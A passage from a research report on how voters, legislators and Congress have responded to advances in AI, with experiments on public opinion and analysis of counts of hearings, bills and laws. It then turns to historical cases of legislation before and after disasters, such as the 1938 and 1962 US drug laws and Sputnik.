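People in the third study also thought existential harms were much less likely than immediate ones, whatever they had read. This fits the polls in which most Americans accept that AI *could* endanger humanity. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from their own message tests that warnings of extinction have not mobilised many people, while harms such as job loss and damage to mental health raise more concern. One barrier they list is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues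 work for campaigning and policy organisations, which have an interest in finding messages that work.

### Telling people that advanced AI is near

If voters are complacent because they think advanced AI is decades away, telling them it will arrive sooner should make them want the government to do more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each group got a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date.

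According to UC Merced's summary of the results, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the nearer dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

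In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself. The researchers suggest that readers may have found it more credible. Someone who read in March 2024 that machines could replace nurses within two years may not have believed it, but the experiment did not test how far people trusted the forecasts. With about 610 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a date's effect of four or five points on support for one of the policies.

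The policies were all about jobs. Someone who comes to think powerful AI is close might want companies to test their models but have no interest in a basic income, so the result is only indirect evidence about laws on frontier models. Still, it makes it less plausible that showing voters METR's chart would be enough to make them demand a law.

### Letting people see what AI can do

Few experiments show people what AI can do rather than telling them, and two that do point in different directions. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023 to improve an email, judge which of two texts was more persuasive and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

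Users were no more afraid of losing their jobs and thought AI more beneficial, although the researchers had predicted more fear and a lower opinion of AI. Users were also less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on it. But they became more favourable to left-wing social policies, and the researchers suspect this was because people who expected to gain from AI were thinking of others who would lose.

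In the second experiment, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

The two demonstrations differ in who is in charge of the task. Someone who gets help with an email is still writing it, but an accountant who watches a video of software doing the accounts may wonder whether she is still needed. If that explains the different results, AI agents that finish whole projects alone could turn users against AI even though chatbots did not. A 2023 experiment whose participants all already had ChatGPT accounts cannot show whether this would happen. Neither study tested how voters react to the kind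 of ability that worries governments most, such as a model breaking into a computer network.

### Statements, petitions and signatures

Most voters will hear about AI from politicians and the news rather than from a demonstration. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, imitated this in an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement, invented for the study, about the economic effects of AI and automation. Others read nothing. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

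Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements had less consistent effects on support for particular policies. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, which suggests that merely mentioning the subject made people slightly more supportive of government action.

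The averages may also hide larger changes. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about automation and jobs. This made them less worried, but their demand for policy rose or fell depending on what they had believed beforehand. If half the participants move up six points and the other half move down six, the average effect is zero even though everyone has reacted.

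Battiston and colleagues then offered participants a choice of three petitions on the website Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, and about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced the share who said they would sign by about 3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that politicising AI weakens mobilisation, and that this helps explain why parties had left the subject alone. However, the drop in stated willingness is small. Only about 340 people signed, about 85 per group if they were evenly spread, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect on actual signatures.

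The gap between the 43% who said they would act and the 3% who did is more informative. About one person acted for every fourteen who said they would, even though the petition was one click away. Polls that ask voters whether they would sign, donate or protest over AI probably overstate how many will do so by a roughly similar factor.

### What legislators believe about their voters

Legislators may not know much about AI, about their constituents' views, or both, and political scientists have studied the second problem much more. In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in a special session on the governor's spending proposals. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Their paper, *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011),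 reports that these legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

Part of the delay between opinion and law may come from legislators who would follow their voters if they knew what the voters wanted. A good poll is cheap compared with a campaign and takes days rather than years. But the New Mexico survey asked about proposals that were about to come to a vote, and most people can say whether they would like a tax rebate. An AI poll that finds 78% in favour of "regulation" in one district and 74% in the next would not help either legislator decide on a particular bill. When a technology is unfamiliar, the wording of a question can also change the results by more than the districts differ, in which case legislators would be responding to the pollster's wording. A useful poll would describe the bill, including what it costs and who objects to it.

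Legislators without such a poll tend to overestimate how conservative their constituents are. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), by Broockman and Christopher Skovron, compared estimates of district opinion on nine issues with guesses collected from 3,765 state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. Politicians of both parties made this error, but Republicans' errors were larger, at more than 20 points on some issues.

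AI was not one of the nine, but a similar error could hurt an AI bill even when a politician correctly guesses that a majority supports it. In the earlier example, where the issue decided the votes of 2% of supporters and 10% of opponents, a legislator who backed a bill with 75% support lost a net one point. If she wrongly believes that support is 60%, she expects to gain 1.2 points and lose 4. Her expected net loss almost triples, to 2.8 points, and she may decide against a vote she might otherwise have risked on principle.

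Broockman and Skovron suspect that the bias arises because conservative citizens contacted politicians more often. In a 2019 study of senior congressional staff, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that those who relied more on business and conservative groups misjudged their constituents' opinions more. On AI, the people who call a legislator's office are likely to be company lobbyists and a few committed campaigners.

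Correcting these errors is harder than the New Mexico experiment suggests. Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. In New Mexico, Butler and Nickerson's letters arrived just before a vote on the matter they described, which may be why legislators used them. If so, a poll on AI would be far more useful to legislators in the week of a committee vote than when no vote is near.

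Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff (2023) ran one of the few field experiments on legislators that dealt with AI itself. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed thousands of state legislators before ChatGPT existed and recorded who followed up on the information they offered. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did. Because clicking a link takes almost no effort, this is evidence of what gets legislators' attention but weak evidence of how they would vote.

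### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT happened to be released between the two surveys, in November 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials: the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
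| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose 18 points, about three times the margin of error. A change in the party mix can't explain the rise, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans, who support regulation less. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, though the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant.

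Support for specific policies, such as rules to make AI systems safe and fair, did not change significantly. Officials may have wanted "regulation" more without wanting any particular rule more. The survey could also have missed a change of less than about ten points, because each official answered only five of the fifteen policy questions, leaving roughly 170 answers per question in each year. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect society by 2050 when they counted "don't know" answers as neutral. When they instead estimated what these people would have said, officials in 2023 were more pessimistic about AI's effects on the economy and democracy.

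This before-and-after comparison has no control group, because every official in the second sample had lived through the release of ChatGPT. Over the same year, OpenAI also released GPT-4, image generators spread, newspapers covered AI heavily and state legislators introduced many more AI bills. Because the samples were separate, we also can't tell from the survey whether any individual official changed their mind. It would have helped to ask about another technology in both years. If support for regulating cryptocurrency had also risen by 18 points, for example, the cause would probably not have been ChatGPT.

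The survey included one experiment. Before asking about AI's effect up to 2100, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group to think of children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive then. The prompt changed answers by 0.12 on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

If ChatGPT did cause the officials' shift, news coverage and other people's alarm are more likely explanations than fright from using it themselves. In the British experiment, people who used ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI. A few paragraphs in a survey can hardly reproduce months of news coverage and alarm, so the experiments may underestimate how much a large capability jump changes opinion once it is widely discussed.

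Across both years, 57% of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. By November 2026, dozens of American communities were voting on whether to restrict data centres.

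## Counts of hearings, bills and laws on AI

Most counts of hearings, bills and laws on AI that newspapers quote come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Nearly all of these counts rose steeply after 2022, but they are easy to misread because each depends on a search rule, and Stanford HAI has changed some of its rules from year to year.

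### Mentions in parliaments

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts mentions of "artificial intelligence", in the local languages, in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries and territories. Mentions rose 21%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, which was more than nine times the 2016 figure.

They define a mention as a legislative session in which the phrase comes up at least once. A whole day's debate on AI counts as one mention, and so does a session on another subject in which one member uses the phrase in passing. The count therefore measures how widely the subject has spread rather than how much time it gets, and it can't rise any further in a parliament that already mentions AI every time it sits. Spain, Ireland and Australia accounted for 582 of the 1,889 mentions in 2024, while 18 of the 75 legislatures had none. China can add at most one a year, because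 its National People's Congress doesn't publish full proceedings and the researchers could search only the premier's annual report.

The series ends there, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no count of mentions. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) uses what is probably a better measure, the share of parliamentary speech. In 33 parliaments, speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of substantive speech in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026, and the part of that debate connected with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all speech that was about AI and work:

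2023: 1.06% × 0.180 = 0.19%

2026: 1.70% × 0.338 = 0.57%

Speech about AI and work tripled, while speech about all other aspects of AI grew from 0.87% to 1.13% of the total. Jobs account for about 60% of the growth in speech about AI. Even in 2026, less than 2% of what members of these parliaments said was about AI. American poll answers also changed more on jobs than on the danger of losing control of AI, so legislators and voters may be responding to the same worry.

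Counting speeches in parliament can miss debate that takes place elsewhere. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. In their preliminary findings, academics led the country's debate on AI while politicians stayed relatively quiet. This may partly reflect the choice of material, since politicians can get attention without writing opinion articles.

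### Witnesses at congressional hearings

Stanford HAI counts the witnesses at US congressional hearings related to AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Its online summary, *Policy and Governance* (2026), describes a dip in 2024 before the rise to 102. The headline claim that the number of witnesses has grown twentyfold since 2017 is correct, but it starts from a base of five people and omits that the 2025 figure was 22% below the 2023 peak.

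A hearing takes up members' time, so the number of witnesses is a better sign of attention than the number of mentions. But the count gives equal weight to a chief executive who answers questions for three hours and an expert on farm drones who speaks for five minutes, and it does not measure what members did afterwards. Between 2017 and 2025, the largest groups of witnesses spoke on the general governance of AI (113) and on national security and defence (74).

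The mix of witnesses has changed a good deal:

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

In 2025, about 38 witnesses came from industry and about 39 from "other", a category that includes civil society and nonprofit organisations. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, which is true only if "other" is excluded. The first row is based on few witnesses, possibly only 23, the smallest number that could produce its four percentages. Three of those 23 would have come from industry.

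Companies' share of witnesses was 27% in the Congress that turned its attention to AI in 2023, almost unchanged from 28% in the one before. It jumped only in 2025, after Republicans had taken control of the White House and the Senate. The decline in government witnesses, from 35% to 10%, has received less attention but may matter as much for legislation, because officials know whether an agency could enforce a proposed rule. Industry testimony doesn't necessarily oppose regulation, so these shares don't show whether the advice favored it.

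### Bills and laws that mention AI

The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to an earlier edition of the AI Index that Hatz and colleagues quote. The 2025 edition gives 171 for 2023 and 221 for 2024. The 2026 edition has no count of federal bills, so this series also ends in 2024.

Stanford HAI counted one state law on AI passed in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and its next report counted 150 in 2025. California passed 20 of those 150. Missouri and Rhode Island have never passed an AI law.

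The researchers find laws by searching their full text for "artificial intelligence", so a law that mentions AI once counts the same as a law entirely about AI. The state laws counted for 2024 include a Massachusetts act that spends $1.26 billion on information technology, of which $25 million, or 2%, is for AI and machine learning. A French law on the list merged two media regulators and mentions AI as a tool for detecting online piracy. The method also undercounts, because Congress often combines many small bills into a large one, such as the annual defence authorisation act, and a dozen AI provisions in such an act count as one law.

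The number of laws also doesn't show whether they tighten or loosen regulation. Montana's law limiting the state's power to restrict computing and California's safety rules both count as AI laws. The problem is worse in Stanford HAI's count of federal "regulations", which went from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58, including an order to undo the previous administration's AI policy and another to challenge state AI laws in court. This count can therefore stay high while the government is deregulating.

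A change of method can alter these counts more than a year of new laws does. The 2025 edition counted 27 national AI laws in the United States and 20 in Russia from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition, which uses a different database, counts 25 in the United States and 5 in Russia, although it covers an extra year. Russia's total fell because the database changed, not because Russia repealed laws.

This makes it hard to say whether state lawmaking has slowed down. Stanford HAI's figures imply growth of 167% in 2024 and only 15% in 2025. But the 2025 edition added laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, even if they didn't contain the phrase. The 2026 edition says it counts only laws that do, so the 2025 figure may be too low for a fair comparison. MultiState's review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, counts 99 laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, a rise of 45%.

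### How many bills become law

The ratio of laws to bills is a rough measure of how much attention turns into law. Both numbers should come from the same source, since dividing a broad count of laws by a narrow count of bills would be meaningless.

| Legislature and year | Source of the count | Bills | Laws | Laws per 100 bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2024 | Stanford HAI | 221 | 4 | 1.8 |
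| States, 2023 | Count quoted by Hatz and colleagues | 191 | 14 | 7.3 |
| States, 2024 | *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 634 | 99 | 15.6 |
| States, 2025 | *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9 |

In 2024, an AI bill in a state legislature was almost nine times as likely to pass as one in Congress. The federal rate may be slightly too high, because some of the four federal laws passed that year may have begun as bills in 2023. Dividing those four laws by all 392 federal bills from both years gives 1.0 laws per 100 bills, not counting any law that passed in 2023.

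Only a few per cent of all bills in Congress become law, so the low passage rate of AI bills is not unusual. Members also introduce many bills in both the House and the Senate. A tracker that counts bill numbers would record the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as two bills and one law. Members introduce some bills that they don't expect to pass, to stake out a position or please a group of voters. When an issue attracts more attention, such bills multiply, and the share of bills that become law falls even if Congress passes as many as before.

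Something similar may have happened in the states. In 2025 they introduced 574 more bills than in 2024 and passed 45 more laws, or about 8 additional laws per 100 additional bills, half the rate of the year before. Legislative attention, measured by bills, nearly doubled, while the number of laws rose by less than half. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* cites an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures who likewise put the number of bills in 2025 at over 1,000, more than twice the number in 2024.

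Most of these bills would not regulate AI companies generally. In response to warnings about 1,000 state AI bills, the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, cites a narrower tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which includes only bills that apply to private organisations generally. As of July 2025 it listed 56 bills, of which six had passed. That is 11 laws per 100 bills, close to the ratio for all state AI bills in 2025, though one more or one fewer law would change it by almost two points. The group also says that state legislators introduce nearly 250,000 bills a year on all subjects, which would make AI bills about half of one per cent of the total.

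No complete count exists of Congress's AI bills or AI laws since 2024. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists one enacted law as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The tracker covers only selected topics, so Congress may have enacted other AI laws. More than 100 people testified to Congress about AI in 2025.

Congressional attention to AI has grown fastest in the activities that demand least of legislators. The number of witnesses at hearings on AI rose sevenfold from 2022 to 2023. Mentions of AI in committee reports, which usually accompany bills that a committee has approved, rose by 84% between the Congress of 2021–22 and that of 2023–24, to 136. Four AI bills passed both chambers in 2024. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts this order, but it would also appear if Congress held hearings to look busy, and the counts alone don't show which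 explanation is right.

### Did attention follow capability?

If legislators' attention follows measured progress in AI, it should rise when the best systems improve. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the highest score rose from 125.8 with OpenAI's GPT-4 to 142.3 with o1, 150 with GPT-5 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the dates of these four releases, and of two more that were widely noticed, beside the counts.

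| Year | Release, with index score where it marked the frontier | Witnesses in Congress | Federal bills | State laws | Mentions in 75 legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT (November) | 18 | 88 | – | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March): 125.8 | 131 | 171 or 181 | 49 | 1,557 |
| 2024 | o1 (December): 142.3 | Below 102 | 221 | 131 | 1,889 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 (August): 150 | 102 | – | 150 | – |
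| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (April); GPT-6 Astra (September): 167 | – | – | – | – |

The witness count has the most years to compare. It rose in 2023, fell in 2024 and rose in 2025. The index set a record in each of those years, so if attention simply followed measured gains, the count should have risen every time. It did so in two years out of three, and someone guessing by tossing a coin would do at least that well half the time:

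P(at least 2 right out of 3) = (3 + 1)/8 = 1/2

The timing does not fit either. Epoch AI estimates that the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, but the number of witnesses fell that year. OpenAI released o1 too late in 2024 to have had much effect on that year's hearings, and the number of witnesses in 2025 was still 29 below the peak.

Visible products fit the counts better. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before the start of 2023, the year witnesses rose from 18 to 131. Nothing in 2024 surprised the public as much, and in January 2025 an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's American download chart. This explanation is right for all three years, which would happen one time in eight if each were a coin toss. But it was chosen after seeing the counts, and every year has some product that one can call striking or overlook. DeepSeek's app also ran a model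 of the same general kind as o1, so even this visible event was partly a delayed effect of a measured gain.

The electoral calendar would explain the rise, fall and rise equally well. Members of Congress spend less time in Washington in election years, so committees might hear fewer witnesses in even years and more in odd ones, whatever AI companies do.

Three changes are too few to show which of these explanations is right. A more sophisticated method wouldn't help, because with only three pairs of numbers even a correlation of 0.99 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Whether attention grew in 2024 also depends on what is counted. The number of witnesses fell that year, but federal bills rose by 29%, worldwide mentions by 21% and state laws by 167%.

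The number of witnesses rose more in 2023 than in any other year, although the index has climbed by more than 40 points since then. The size of that increase makes ChatGPT, a product that millions of people could try, a more likely trigger than a benchmark score. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts also attribute the surge in regulation to ChatGPT. The main difficulty is separating its effect from that of GPT-4, which followed less than four months later. Even monthly counts might not do this, because both came out before most of the 2023 hearings.

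Congress has also paid attention to AI without a popular product to prompt it. According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled from the 2017–18 Congress to the 2019–20 Congress. The count started low and a mention takes little effort, but the increase shows that legislators can take an interest in a technology before voters do.

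The witness count for 2026 will be a better test than any earlier count. 2026 was an election year, so the count should fall if it follows the electoral calendar. If visible events drive attention, it should rise because of Claude Mythos Preview and the summer's security incidents. A rise still wouldn't show whether such events or measured gains were responsible, because the index also rose 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. To separate the two, researchers would need a large gain that the public hardly noticed, followed by several months without a famous product or an accident.

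### What senators discussed in 2023 and 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, as part of a wider Senate effort to prepare AI legislation. Twenty-one people testified, for 15 hours in all, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, though these totals don't show what legislators learned from them. Three of the hearings dealt with general rules and principles, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former AI company insiders.

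Leach went through the testimony passage by passage, grouping statements that expressed the same idea. She found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up.

The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of one day helping to tackle climate change and cure cancer, but added that current systems couldn't do so. Leach argues that senators tended to drop such qualifications. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among the productive uses of AI. Some academics were just as optimistic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of AI safety, estimated the value of AI as capable as humans at $14 quadrillion or more.

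The second idea was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image at another hearing. Some of the expert witnesses had publicly called for a pause in AI development, but Blumenthal said "I don't think it's going to happen".

The third was that American companies are defending American values, so heavy regulation would help China. One chief executive warned the senators against copying Chinese rules, and IBM's representative asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than of the technology. Senator Chris Coons worried about how to promote AI that strengthens open societies, given that China wants its systems to reinforce Communist Party values.

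If Leach is right, more attention could make some laws less likely. A senator who has come to believe, after 15 hours of testimony, that AI is both extremely valuable and unstoppable will probably not propose to slow it down. Few bills pass, and on this account some options are never even drafted, so counts of bills leave them out.

There are good reasons to discount Leach's argument somewhat. She is openly critical of the industry and was looking for framings that serve its interests. She illustrates each idea with examples but doesn't report how often it came up compared with others, such as fraud or the loss of privacy. She also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her own list shows a large share rather than an overwhelming one. She says in one place that ten of sixteen witnesses were from the industry, but the list has 21 names, of which eight (38%)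 are labeled only as technology industry and three more as partly so.

Some of the quotations can also be read as calls for regulation. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush in the Wild West, with no rules and few law enforcers to prevent crimes. Someone who makes this comparison has given up on stopping AI, but is clearly asking for rules and enforcement. At the first hearing, Altman proposed that a federal agency license the most powerful models. The senators may have ruled out a pause early on, but they had not ruled out regulation, so their belief that AI was unstoppable can explain only a small part of why so few bills became law.

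## Earlier technologies: laws made before and after disasters

Congress has paid close attention to AI only since 2023, so its record is too short to show whether a worried legislature will act before a disaster, but the records for some older technologies are long enough. Scholars of regulation commonly assert that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit this pattern. But Sputnik, in vitro fertilisation, recombinant DNA and the chemicals that destroy ozone had caused no disaster when legislatures considered them. The results ranged from two laws within a year to no law.

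### Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

The US food and drug law of 1906 did not require companies to test a medicine before selling it. In March 1933, officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and three outside lawyers began drafting a replacement. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill that June and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand. Congress took its final vote five years and one day after the bill was introduced, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by Cavers, one of the lawyers.

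Democrats had large majorities in both chambers throughout those years, yet the bill kept stalling. Almost every member of the House had manufacturers, farmers or druggists in his district who would have to obey it. Newspapers feared losing advertising and mostly ignored the bill. Cavers found only one front-page mention of it in the *New York Times*, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA power over some advertising, and the bill died. The Senate passed a new version in 1937, but the House did nothing with it.

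Meanwhile, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and very effective drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of this "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and began shipping it in early September 1937. It killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). FDA inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons. They had the legal power to seize it only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and would have had no such power if Massengill had called it a "solution".

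President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The disaster changed the law's content as well as its timing. The 1938 Act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, which none of the earlier bills would have done. Cavers thought the deaths could have happened even if Congress had passed one of those bills.

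Bargaining over the bill continued after the deaths. Apple growers, who disliked federal limits on pesticide residue, persuaded a House committee to add a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The House passed the bill with that clause in June 1938, and negotiators from the two chambers then weakened the clause.

The effect of public anger is harder to judge. A history by the FDA credits a public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018), from the Food and Drug Law Institute, likewise doubts that the bill could have passed without the public's support. But Cavers wrote, five months after the law passed, that the public "knew little or nothing" of what Congress was doing. Consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to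 the bill. Cavers had worked on the bill and blamed the press for its troubles, but the FDA also has a reason to stress the outcry, since the disaster justified the agency's new powers.

Both accounts could be partly true. Women's organisations had campaigned for the bill for years, and legislators could react to the deaths of children without waiting for most voters to follow the details. Cavers also thought some new law was nearly always likely to pass, because the industries feared losing their customers' goodwill if they won outright. If so, the disaster mainly made the law stronger and brought it forward.

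### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. His main complaints were high prices and misleading advertisements, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The bill he introduced made slow progress.

Thalidomide had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. People took it as a sleeping pill, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer that he suspected the drug was causing severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

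In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. She could do so because of the 1938 Act, which Congress had passed after an earlier drug disaster. The Act thus helped prevent a much larger disaster a generation later. The protection was incomplete, because the company that hoped to sell thalidomide had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials. About 20,000 Americans took them, and 17 babies were born with deformities linked to the drug.

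According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver told the press about thalidomide in July 1962 to revive his bill. President Kennedy signed the amendments about three months later, on 10 October. Kefauver acted much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do when a window opens, except that he also helped to open it. Public concern came after his proposal, and he was partly responsible for it.

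The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get consent from the people they tested it on. Companies also had to wait for the FDA to approve a new drug before selling it, whereas previously they could sell it if the FDA did not object in time. However, the amendments no longer included most of Kefauver's measures to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

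Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Reformers had wanted that rule for other reasons, and they got it passed while Congress was paying attention to birth defects. The FDA had drafted other provisions with thalidomide in mind. A disaster can therefore lead legislators to pass measures that have little to do with it, provided someone has already written them and no powerful opponent objects too strongly.

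Tantibanchachai reports that FDA approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the following decade. Critics blamed the law's effectiveness rule for the drop, but some of the missing drugs presumably didn't work, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from other changes in the industry.

In Britain, doctors prescribed thalidomide freely and hundreds of children were affected. Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and it took effect only in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. The United States, with 17 known cases, had a law within a year of Lenz's warning, while Britain took about seven years. The severity of the harm can't explain this difference. The main reason may be that Congress already had a bill before it and had held more than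 two years of hearings on the drug industry. Britain also set up a voluntary system for reviewing new drugs in 1963, which probably made a statute seem less urgent.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. It harmed nobody, but a rocket that could launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Of the six histories, this is the closest to a jump in AI capability that frightens people but does no damage.

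President Eisenhower tried to calm people down, telling reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. In private, his officials thought Sputnik had helped them, because it had flown over many countries without protest, which made it easier for the United States to launch spy satellites later. The Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, saw Sputnik as an issue that could help both his party and his career. According to an aide cited in NASA's history of the period, Johnson began planning an inquiry that same night.

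We might expect the public to have panicked first and Congress to have followed. A seminar in Washington a year later heard evidence to the contrary from Donald Michael, a social psychologist. His summary of the polls is in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958):

- Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, about 17% had a realistic idea of what one was, and the share barely changed after Sputnik despite the flood of news coverage.
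- In one national survey, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level.
- In Minnesota, 65% thought the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days. It took almost four months.

Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged the public mood from the newspapers. Several of his polls covered only one or two places, so they are imperfect evidence about the whole country. American Heritage reports that Gallup soon found half of Americans believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles and long-distance rockets. This suggests that concern grew after the first few weeks, perhaps because politicians and reporters kept telling people to be concerned. It doesn't necessarily contradict Michael, because people could think the Soviets were ahead without being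 very alarmed.

Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958, less than ten months after Sputnik's launch. The act created NASA, which opened in October and took over the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. The National Defense Education Act followed on 2 September, providing student loans and paying for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Reformers had been discussing changes to schools for most of a decade, according to Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007). WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* describes strong resistance to federal aid, especially from Southern politicians who feared that it would force their schools to integrate. Calling the new aid a defence measure made it easier to support.

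Sputnik is good evidence that Congress can act quickly on a jump in capability that has hurt nobody, even when most voters aren't especially worried. It is much weaker evidence that Congress would restrain an industry in the same circumstances, because the two laws provided money and created jobs without requiring any company to stop what it was doing. If a foreign rival took the lead in AI, Congress might respond in the same way, with more funding for American AI and possibly fewer rules.

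### In vitro fertilisation in Britain

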